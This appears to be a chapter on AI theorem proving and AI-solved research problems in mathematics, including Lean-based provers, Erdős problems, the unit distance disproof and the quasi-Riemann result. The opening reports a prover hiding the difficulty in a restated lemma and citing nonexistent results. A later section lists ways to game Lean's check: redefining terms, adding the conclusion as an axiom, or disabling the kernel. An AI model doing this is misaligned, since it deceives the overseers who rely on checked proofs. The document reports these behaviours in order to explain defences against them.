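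The drawback is that Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. It has a placeholder called *sorry*, which closes any goal without proof, so a user can sketch an argument and fill the gaps later. However, counting the gaps is a poor measure of progress because one gap can contain the whole difficulty. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) examines its system's best sketches for problems the system had failed to solve. The system had often moved the difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and telling it not to didn't help. Other sketches relied on "established results" that do not exist.

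### AlphaProof and its practice problems

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proving theorems in Lean. A goal corresponds to a board position, a tactic to a move and a finished proof to a win.

People have written too few Lean proofs to train such a system by imitation. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company fine-tuned a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of formal statements as 80 million. Some translations were presumably wrong, but AlphaProof can still train on them because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that it can try to prove or disprove.

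AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps and trains on each proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, which helps it solve harder problems. In Go, the opponent improved along with the program, so the games stayed suitably difficult. AlphaProof has no such opponent and relies instead on a large supply of problems at every level of difficulty.

This may still not be enough for a very hard problem, because if every attempt fails, the system has no successful proof to learn from. During the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of each contest problem, trained on the ones it could prove or disprove, and continued until it found a full solution. A variation might restrict the problem to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some bound. Jason Rute relayed these examples on a Lean discussion forum in August 2024, from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli.

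An algebra problem from that Olympiad shows how such practice could help. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. Suppose one variant restricts α to whole numbers. The sum is then αn(n + 1)/2, and the condition holds exactly when α is even. This suggests the right answer but gives no way to rule out fractions.

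Suppose another variant restricts α to values between 0 and 1. The first nonzero term is the m-th, for some m greater than 1, and it equals 1. The sum of the first m terms is then 1, which is not a multiple of m, so no such α works. This is the main idea of the full solution. The solver must still notice that subtracting an even number from α doesn't change whether it works, so only values from −1 to 1 matter, and then treat negative fractions similarly.

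Test-time training of this kind is easy-to-hard transfer to a single hard problem. The system practises on easier variants, and the skill has to carry over only once. Transfer can fail as it did in OMEGA's transformative tests, if one method solves all the solvable variants but is useless for the target. But Lean also checks the target, so failed transfer wastes computing time and never produces a wrong answer that looks right, as it could for an overseer who can't check the hard task.

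AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. With a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems. Aristotle proved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad in Lean, and in 2026 formal provers began to settle open research problems, including several posed by Paul Erdős.

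### Partial credit from lemmas

Aristotle also searches over tactics, using a formula much like AlphaGo Zero's. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but if that tactic leaves several goals, the system must prove all of them. Aristotle therefore picks the most promising tactic and then works first on whichever remaining goal looks hardest. Otherwise it might spend hours on an easy goal before finding that another was false. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, so that it can abandon false ones.

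The search runs inside a second process that works in ordinary language. A language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas with short proofs, and states each lemma in Lean. The search tries to prove them, and the model then receives the results and revises the lemmas that remain unproved. Because the checker accepts or rejects each lemma separately, its yes-or-no results provide a kind of partial credit. The informal proofs can be wrong in places. One failed to distinguish a sequence that decreases at some point from one that always decreases, but Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the gap while writing the Lean proof.

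Aristotle also retrains on its own attempts. This let it solve problems it otherwise could not solve with the same search budget. Retraining was especially useful when a problem involved concepts for which Lean's library had only basic facts, because the model learned to chain basic commands into larger steps. The small transformer in the letter-rewriting game learned its shortcuts in a similar way.

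It also introduced concepts of its own. In a problem about a two-player game, it defined the function

f(k) = k√2 / (2k − 1)

which the problem never mentions, and used it to track the state of play. This is closer to the substitution x = t − 2/t than any shortcut in the rewriting game, though people who train for contests make such definitions routinely.

### Erdős problem 728

Erdős posed a great many questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes the first that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by AI without human mathematical help. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which

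a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. For example, 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!. The question is how large the gap a + b − n can be, which is 2 in this example. The new theorem says that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many solutions have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. This remains true if a and b must both stay between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, which excludes some easy solutions.

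The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. The condition then becomes

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

with C(n, k) again the number of ways to choose k things from n. The proof checks this one prime at a time. By a theorem of Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. Take m = 5, which is 101 in binary. Adding 101 to itself involves two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 is indeed divisible by 2 exactly twice. For k = 2 the condition holds, since C(7, 2) = 21 divides 252. For k = 3 it fails, since C(8, 3) = 56 does not. The trouble is that m + 3 = 8 contains three factors of 2, and there are only two carries.

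A good m must therefore produce many carries in every relevant base, and none of the k numbers after it may be divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. Few numbers fail either condition, and counting the failures shows that, for large M, at least one number from M to 2M is a good m.

Kevin Barreto, who operated the AI systems, announced a first proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, had written an informal argument, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. But the question on the website was vague, and participants in the site's forum decided that the proof settled only one version of it. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they thought Erdős had meant. It answered yes, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof on 6 January.

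Some participants thought the second proof had used a person's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it had not, and Terence Tao vouched for the proof's autonomy. The evidence for autonomy is testimony and a public discussion, because a Lean proof contains no record of who had the idea. People did choose which question to answer.

A forum participant with a record of finding older solutions to supposedly new results searched the literature and found no earlier solution to this one. The method was less new, since Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar arguments about carries. When participants asked Pomerance about the proof, he said he could probably get a similar result by modifying his earlier argument, and he soon did, with a slightly stronger bound. The AI proof differs from his earlier work by letting k grow with m and treating a more complicated divisor. In OMEGA's terms,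 the AI proof looks like exploratory generalisation, the extension of a known strategy to a case it had not covered.

### Guiding a search and certifying a result

A proof checker can play two roles. It can guide the search by returning errors and unproved goals while the system is still looking for an argument, or it can certify an argument already found by informal reasoning. People often describe both kinds of result as formal proof search. In problem 728, the plan came from GPT-5.2 Pro's informal argument. Aristotle used Lean to fill in the details, and Lean then certified the result.

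*LeanMarathon* (2026) is a clearer case of certification. It formalized in Lean all seven main theorems from two papers that had already proved results on Erdős problems with AI help. This required 258 lemmas and theorems in total. For one of the problems, the AI system that found the main argument had worked in ordinary language.

If feedback from Lean led a system to a new strategy, an overseer can't conclude that the success will carry over to subjects without a checker. If the strategy came from informal reasoning, the system might reason equally well in those subjects, but the overseer would find it harder to tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

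Tsoukalas and colleagues built AlphaProof Nexus, which uses feedback from Lean to guide its search for proofs. In the simplest version, a language model edits a proof sketch, Lean reports errors, and the model tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the model leaves notes for the next session. The full version can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, and it keeps a population of sketches, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Since Lean cannot rank unfinished proofs, a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. This reintroduces an unreliable evaluator, but its mistakes can only misdirect effort, because Lean still checks every proof.

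One of its results answers Erdős problem 125. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. In an example run, the agent guessed that the answer was no and split the argument into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three. The agent judged the fourth too large and broke it up, first looking for powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, then studying the gaps near them. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

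Near-coincidences between powers of 3 and 4 help because they leave gaps in the sums. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so no sum falls in the range from 207 to 242. The full proof combines gaps at many scales to show that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero.

### Success rates and costs

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and proved nine, or 2.5%. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 9%, from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements come from seven problems, and that the system resolved only four of these without qualification.

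The simple version later proved all nine too. The full version cost between a half and a fifth as much on two problems, including 125, but roughly twice as much on most of the others. The comparison covers only problems the full version had solved, so it doesn't show whether the simple version could solve any that the full version had not. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor the simple version with smaller language models solved any of the nine, which suggests that the plans came mainly from the strong general-purpose model.

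The reported cost was a few hundred dollars per solved problem, which excludes the cost of failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the nine proofs would have cost nearly $12,000 apiece. *h1* (2026) uses the same convention to compare another prover on six of these problems, and reports no cost for problem 125 because every attempt ran out of time in Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom measured costs on a fixed set instead. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal, and five models had one attempt at each with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. That comes to about $10,000 per result. Further attempts by GPT-6 Astra, with varying budgets, brought its total to five:

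| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total. On 56 of the other conjectures, the model failed in all 172 repeated attempts. Its successes were concentrated on a few problems, two of which it solved every time. It sometimes solved the same problem with different arguments. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74.

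### Wrong statements and missing definitions

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement captures the intended question. In their survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) make this a central theme and note that a checked proof need not be new or important.

The formal version of problem 125 originally used "natural density", which exists only if a set's share of the numbers up to N settles to a limit. So a set can lack positive natural density merely because its share never settles. After the agent proved results on this reading for problems 125 and 741, the researchers changed the wording and ran it again. In another case, the agent answered a question by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A language model wrote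 the formal statements for the integer sequences, and the agent first had to prove that each definition gave the right opening terms. People then reviewed the successes.

A search can also exploit loopholes in the checking process. For example, a submission might redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's check. Adamczewski and Bloom used a separate program, Comparator, which requires the original statement and definitions, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. This still requires trusting the kernel, Comparator and the protected environment it runs in.

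Some subjects lack the necessary definitions. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, covers number theory and combinatorics well, and Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in such areas. In other areas, a model may find a correct argument that uses standard results Mathlib lacks, and rebuilding those results in Lean can take more work than the argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The problem is harder in subjects with no agreed definitions. To use Lean on the assistant's million lines of code, an overseer would first have to define "safe to run" precisely enough to state it as a theorem.

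## Measuring insight by hint length: the unit distance problem

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it does not measure how much insight the proof took. In May 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, prompted by an AI result on one of Paul Erdős's favourite problems, proposed measuring this by the length of the shortest hint that would have let experts rebuild the proof. The proposal appears in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where nine mathematicians give a shortened version of the AI's proof and then comment on it separately.

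### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. We can call that distance 1, since scaling the whole set of points doesn't change the number of such pairs. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. On a grid of whole numbers, a point has eight others at distance √17, because 17 = 1² + 4² and the steps of 1 and 4 can go in either order and either direction. At distance √65 it has sixteen, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². In general, if a number is the product of t different primes that each leave a remainder of 1 after division by 4, the number of steps is

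4 × 2^t

17 is one such prime, and 65 = 5 × 13 is a product of two. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns steps of length √65 into unit distances, so every point far enough from the edge has sixteen neighbours at distance 1.

Each further prime doubles the number of neighbours. But it also lengthens the steps, and the grid must be large enough to hold them. The best balance gives about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

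pairs, where c is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0. If he was right, the maximum would eventually fall below n^1.001, and below any other fixed power greater than 1. The best upper bound anyone has proved, n^(4/3) up to a constant factor, dates from 1984.

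Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. In April 2026 Thomas Bloom included the problem in his top ten, partly to answer people who had concluded from earlier AI successes that Erdős's problems were all trivial.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, but the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the paper names only OpenAI as its author.

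### Fixed primes and a growing number system

A grid point can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 17 is no longer prime, because 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). Every step of length √17 is one of these two factors, possibly rotated by quarter turns. With t such primes, the solver picks one factor from each pair, which gives the 2^t choices.

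Now allow coordinates of the form a + b√2. The same prime splits into four factors:

17 = (1 + √2 + √2i)(1 + √2 − √2i)(1 − √2 + √2i)(1 − √2 − √2i)

They form two mirror-image pairs, and picking one from each pair gives four choices instead of two. Two of the products are the old steps 1 + 4i and 1 − 4i. The other two are −3 + 2√2i and −3 − 2√2i, which also have squared length 9 + 8 = 17. One prime now gives sixteen steps, compared with eight in the ordinary grid.

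The price is that each point now takes four whole numbers to describe instead of two, so the set contains many more points. Call this number D, the *degree* of the number system. On his blog What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), Terence Tao gives a rough calculation of the balance. With t primes of size about T, there are about T^(Dt/2) points, and each has about 2^(Dt/2) neighbours. The number of unit distances is then about

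n × 2^(Dt/2) = n^(1 + log 2/log T)

D and t cancel, so the gain depends only on the size of the primes. In Erdős's grid, D is always 2, so a larger set requires more, and therefore larger, primes. T then grows and the gain shrinks to nothing. The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and let D grow. T then stays the same, so the gain does too.

This calculation leaves out some losses. In larger number systems a number may factorise in more than one way, and some choices of factors don't correspond to any number in the system. The proof therefore sorts the choices into classes. If there are many more choices than classes, some class must contain many choices, and dividing one choice by another in the same class does give a number in the system. This works only if the number of classes grows slowly enough, and adding one square root after another makes it grow too fast. In the 1960s Golod and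 Shafarevich had already found infinite towers of number systems in which it grows slowly enough, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had later shown how to make chosen primes split at every level of the tower.

The original proof did not calculate the gain in the exponent. The shortened proof uses powers of the single prime 101, with exponents of about 8 × 10^17, and gives a gain of about 6 × 10^−38. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised this to 0.014, and by July the best known value was 0.0358. Sawin described the 0.014 gain as roughly 1% more pairs per doubling of the number of points, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*.

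Such a gain matters only for enormous sets. Going by the main terms of the two formulas, even the July construction overtakes Erdős's grid only when n has about a hundred million digits, so a program search like AlphaEvolve could not have found it by selecting for higher scores.

### The cost of a hint

The automatic theorem proving group that Gowers leads in Cambridge has an informal idea of what makes a problem difficult, which it calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. In Gowers's version, experts replace the computer and a hint replaces the program, so what the experts already know doesn't add to the hint's length.

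An expert can always do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possible hints of that length. For 10 bits, that means about a thousand tries, and for 40 bits about a trillion. A longer hint can also save work later, so Gowers adds the time t that the experts need to reconstruct the proof once they have the hint. The cost is then about

2^k + t

Suppose a proof would take a billion steps without a hint, a million with the best 10-bit hint, and a thousand with the best 40-bit hint. The 10-bit hint gives the lowest total of tries to find the hint plus steps afterward, just over a million, because finding the 40-bit hint would take a trillion tries.

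Gowers notes that the formula leaves out the time experts spend exploring possible hints. If following up a wrong hint takes as long as following up the right one, the total is closer to 2^k × t. An extra bit of hint is then worth having only if it at least halves the remaining work.

The length of a hint also depends on how one writes it down. Gowers imagines a hint book in which frequently useful hints have short codes. "Try induction" would have a very short one, while a hint that helps with only one problem would need spelling out. But some short hints are very surprising, and he thinks the measure should charge more for those. Information theory offers a standard way to do this, which is to charge

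log₂(1/p)

bits for a hint that experts would have given a probability of p. A hint with even odds costs 1 bit, and one that experts consider 1% likely costs 6.6.

This turns "needs a new idea" into a quantity. A problem that is only harder by degree, such as the marble problem with thirty-six more colours, raises t and leaves k near zero, while one that is harder in kind has a large k for the solver in question. A student who has practised the substitution that solved the quintic needs no hint to use it, and one who hasn't needs perhaps a dozen bits. On the octagon problem, DeepSeek-R1 needed a hint to use an approach that it could list itself, and picking one approach from a list of eight takes only 3 bits. The scale has no natural point at which a new idea begins. How large a k a solver can manage depends on how many tries it can make, and a thousand times as many tries adds about ten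 bits.

One could measure something similar for a language model. If the model uses the right strategy in one of every 2^k attempts, the measure is k bits. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is about 13 bits, and training that raises the rate to one half reduces it to 1 bit. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates strategies or only makes rare ones common then becomes a question of how many bits training can remove.

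### Three hints for the disproof

Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. It would be worth 1 bit if experts had thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, but most of them believed it, so the hint is worth more. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

A related problem had misled Gowers. Erdős had asked how few different distances n points can have. The points form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so if there are only m different distances, some distance must occur at least n(n − 1)/(2m) times. If the unit distance conjecture were true, no distance could occur more than n^(1+o(1)) times, so there would have to be at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had proved this consequence, with a bound of about n/log n, and Gowers therefore expected that someone would eventually prove the conjecture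 too.

The second hint is to take the best known construction and generalise it. This advice is useful in many problems, so its code would be short. Gowers thinks an expert given this hint could get without more help from the grid to numbers of the form a + bi, and from there to larger number systems.

Gowers asked Sawin, also one of the nine, for the third hint. Sawin suggested a sequence of number systems of growing degree, with the primes kept bounded. He thought this would have helped a great deal but probably would not have reduced the rest of the proof to an exercise. Many of the remaining ideas were already in the literature, and Gowers allows at most a generic hint to look those up.

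Gowers doesn't calculate the total hint length, but his impression is that it is fairly short, even allowing for surprise. He guesses that the Guth–Katz proof would need a sequence of hints "quite a bit longer" than this, because it combined several surprising ideas whose connection to the problem was not obvious. He admits to "speculating wildly".

The comparison matters to him because he at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting to the idea that AI might soon overtake mathematicians, then was relieved the next morning to learn it was a disproof. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He suggested that AI might, for the moment, have an advantage on problems with short hints, but he also bet that it would soon solve many problems that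 would be harder to explain away.

The total length of the hints is only part of the difficulty, because it also matters whether a solver can tell that a hint is working. Suppose the three hints cost 5, 5 and 15 bits. If the solver sees progress after each correct one, finding them all takes at most

2^5 + 2^5 + 2^15 = 32,832

tries. If only the finished proof reveals that all three were right, it can take 2^25, or about 34 million. Partial credit helped in the Manufactoria experiment for the same reason.

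Sawin's explanation of why people missed the construction suggests that mathematicians got very little feedback of this kind on the unit distance problem. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid, which is to take ever larger sets of points from one larger number system, only gives Erdős's old bound again, because the primes still have to grow. The improvement appears only if the degree of the number system grows while the primes stay bounded. A mathematician who tried several systems would therefore find none noticeably better than the others, and would have no reason to try an endless sequence of them.

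Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, came closer than most because he had in effect already acted on the first two hints, having briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Even someone who knows the general plan must decide how large the primes and the set of points should be, and how much splitting to require. His failure is weak evidence because he spent so little time on the problem, but it suggests that the third hint helps more than its short length implies.

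### How original was the idea?

Alon and colleagues agree that the result is impressive but give different accounts of what made it possible. According to Bloom, a mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, and believe that other number systems were worth exploring. They would also have had to know enough class field theory, the part of number theory that deals with the towers, to recognise that existing results supply the systems needed for the argument. If one good mathematician in ten met each of these four conditions, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

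That is about 13 bits, but not all of Bloom's conditions are hints. The first is about attention. A problem can stay open because too few suitable people work on it, even if the missing hint is short. Bloom credits the AI with enormous patience and wide technical knowledge. He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a construction, and even less so when he saw that it was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* similarly attributes the success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known approaches.

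Arul Shankar gives the model more credit, concluding that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. He sees two changes of perspective in the proof. The first, fixing the primes and varying the number system, is familiar in some parts of number theory. The second, using a tower of growing degree, is much less common in problems of this kind. He read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, quickly tried a wide range of ideas, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

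Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if people with the expertise of the nine had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had worked on it for as long as the nine spent on the AI's proof, they would have found one. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to bring such a group together.

Wood's imagined meeting would have started with some of the hints. Asking the group to find a counterexample gives away the first, and inviting number theorists to work on a geometry problem gives away much of the second. Her claim could therefore be true even if the people actually working on the problem would have needed a long sequence of hints. It is also compatible with Shankar's view, since a group of experts might have had the same ingenious idea.

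Wood also warns that looking at a single success leaves out all the times an AI wrongly claimed a proof. Daniel Litt says the most productive use of AI in mathematics so far has been to go through whole lists of problems and solve some of them. He knows of only a few famous problems that were solved by a short, clever argument, and says that well-known problems in his own field usually need new theory. AI successes may therefore include an unusually large share of problems with short hints.

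### Different experts, hindsight and machines

One objection to this measure is that hint length depends on the experts. To a number theorist, "use a Golod–Shafarevich tower" is a short hint, but someone who has worked only on the geometry of point sets might also need a textbook. Adding a specialist to the group shortens the hint without changing the proof. Hints also get shorter over time. By July, according to Tao, another mathematician had named the technique "vertical amplification" and a separate group had used it on another problem, so "let the degree grow" may soon have a short code in the hint book.

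Another difficulty is hindsight. Gowers and Sawin wrote their hints after the answer was known, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. It is also impossible to be sure that a given hint is the shortest, and there may be a short hint for the Guth–Katz proof that nobody has noticed. A fairer test would give the hints one at a time to a solver who had not seen the answer. Few mathematicians now qualify, but a language model trained before May 2026 would. Sun, Zhou and colleagues used much the same method on the octagon problem.

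The route matters too. What's new describes an intermediate construction, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that adds the square roots of many primes to the number system. The number of primes and the degree both grow, and the result is

n^(1 + c/log log log n)

unit distances. The extra exponent still tends to 0, so this doesn't disprove the n^(1+o(1)) conjecture. It does beat Erdős's grid, and it disproves a stronger conjecture that the grid is optimal up to the constant c. It also needs much less number theory. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a computer-checked disproof of that stronger conjecture. Tao can easily imagine a history in which somebody found the intermediate construction first and later replaced the square roots with towers. On that route, each step brings a visible improvement, so a solver would have less to guess at once.

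Finally, ideas that take people a long time to test may take a machine much less. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* summarizes the model's reasoning. In it, the model tests high-dimensional cubes, roots of unity, powers of (3 + 4i)/5, and arrangements borrowed from finite arithmetic, and usually rejects each within a paragraph or two. A person might spend days on some of these. A solver that can reject wrong ideas this quickly can try many more of them, so it can manage without a longer hint.

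But the model also missed simplifications that people found quickly. It used many different primes once each, so it had to balance the number of primes against the losses. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that high powers of a single prime would work instead. The model also built its towers in steps of degree three, although steps of degree two are simpler.

We can't count the model's attempts from the summary, because someone has rewritten it. Success rates over repeated runs would be better evidence, and OpenAI did measure how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's staff gave the problem to Mythos soon after the announcement. Mythos often took a different route, with a result that Litt called "a bit worse", but it reportedly found OpenAI's solution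 as well. One disproof that Anthropic published, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, refutes only the stronger conjecture. Anthropic's staff already knew that a counterexample existed, so if their instructions hinted at this, Mythos had already received the first hint.

When experts say a problem needs a deep new idea, they are therefore estimating how long a hint people like them would need to solve it. Before May 2026, most experts would have estimated a very long hint for this disproof, since they thought no disproof existed.

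## Research problems solved by AI: how new were the ideas?

The pessimist's first premise was that the hard problems that matter need strategies absent from the training problems. Open research problems are a natural test of this premise because nobody has a worked solution that a model could imitate. But the strategy needed to solve an open problem may already exist. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old ones.

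Most of the best-known AI results of 2026 seem to rest on an explicit construction, a tool from another field, or a long argument using known methods. It is much harder to find one that rests on a new concept or theory, which is what people usually mean when they say a problem needs a new idea.

### Counterexamples and constructions

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, then 87 years old, concerns maps whose coordinates are polynomials, such as

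F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

According to the Jacobian conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point. The map (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and it has a polynomial inverse, (u − v², v). The map (x², y) has determinant 2x, which varies from point to point, and it has no inverse because it sends (x, y) and (−x, y) to the same point.

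The counterexample is a map in three complex variables, given by polynomials of degree 7. Its Jacobian determinant is constant, but it sends different points to the same place. It also gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Liu notes that experts care mostly about two dimensions, where the question is still open.

Checking the map requires only expanding the determinant and doing a calculation at two points, and within a day people had verified it in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean. Finding the map was much harder. Three general polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, and their determinant can have 1,330, all of which must vanish except the constant one. A blind search would not have found the map, so Alpöge and Claude must have exploited some structure, but the finished map does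 not show how they found it. A correct counterexample is therefore weak evidence about the originality of the method.

Some constructions also need a long argument. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction. The manuscript gives the six-dimensional sphere a complex structure, meaning a consistent way to use complex numbers as local coordinates. This answers a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947.

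GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 shows more of the method. The problem concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of 2 have this property, and for n = 4 they give 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have it, and the largest is only 7. Powers of 2 need N to be half of 2^n, and the best earlier construction had lowered this to about 0.22 × 2^n. Erdős conjectured that N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. The model's construction eventually gets below every such fraction by using larger and larger matrices whose determinants shrink towards 0.

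Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the proof, found it more natural to restate it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. As with the unit distance disproof, people already had constructions that gave partial results but lacked a family of constructions that kept improving.

Some disproofs are not constructions of this kind. Erdős problem 74 concerns networks that are nearly *bipartite*, meaning that two colours are nearly enough to give linked points different colours. The conjecture was that for any function f(n) that grows without limit, however slowly, some infinite network needs infinitely many colours even though deleting at most f(n) links is enough to make any n of its points bipartite. To refute this, GPT-6 Astra had to prove that if f grows slowly enough, three colours are enough for every network that meets this condition.

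The argument is elementary. It deletes a few links at a time to remove longer and longer loops with an odd number of links, until two colours are enough. Then it puts the links back in reverse order, carefully controlling where the third colour appears. This "disproof" is a general theorem with a short proof that people had missed, so Gowers's relief that the unit distance result was only a disproof would not apply here.

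### Quasi-Riemann: a new arrangement of known ideas

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One way to measure this is to give each power of a prime p the weight log p and add up the weights of all the prime powers up to X. Number theorists call the total a von Mangoldt sum. It is close to X (for X = 10 it is about 7.8), and the size of the error depends on where the Riemann zeta function, a function of a complex variable, equals zero. If none of its zeros has a real part above σ, the error is at most about

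X^σ

apart from logarithmic factors. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros have real part 1/2, except for some trivial ones that don't matter here. For X = 10^16 this limits the error to roughly 10^8.

Until 2026, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts of all zeros stay below some fixed limit less than 1. An internal OpenAI model proved it that autumn. One manuscript gives a limit of 7/8 and another gives 11/12, as kwnorton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. With a limit of 7/8, the error for X = 10^16 could still be as large as 10^14.

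Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never expected to see this proved in his lifetime, but specialists who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas in it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Keating says the proof uses things that people "had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Some of the techniques came from earlier work by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł.

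The manuscript runs to 49 pages. A few weeks later, Radziwiłł reported summarising the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. In the terms of the previous section, such an expert would need a hint of at most half a page. But Radziwiłł had helped create some of the tools, so others might need a longer hint.

Quasi-Riemann is therefore an extremely important problem whose solution drew heavily on strategies already in the literature. It counts against the first premise if "absent from the training problems" means absent from everything the model has read. It is less clear how much people contributed to the solution. OpenAI has said that it departed from its standard procedure for this work, and people edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable.

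### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the full hypothesis. The method also proves the generalised hypothesis, a similar claim about a wider family of functions. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that it is correct.

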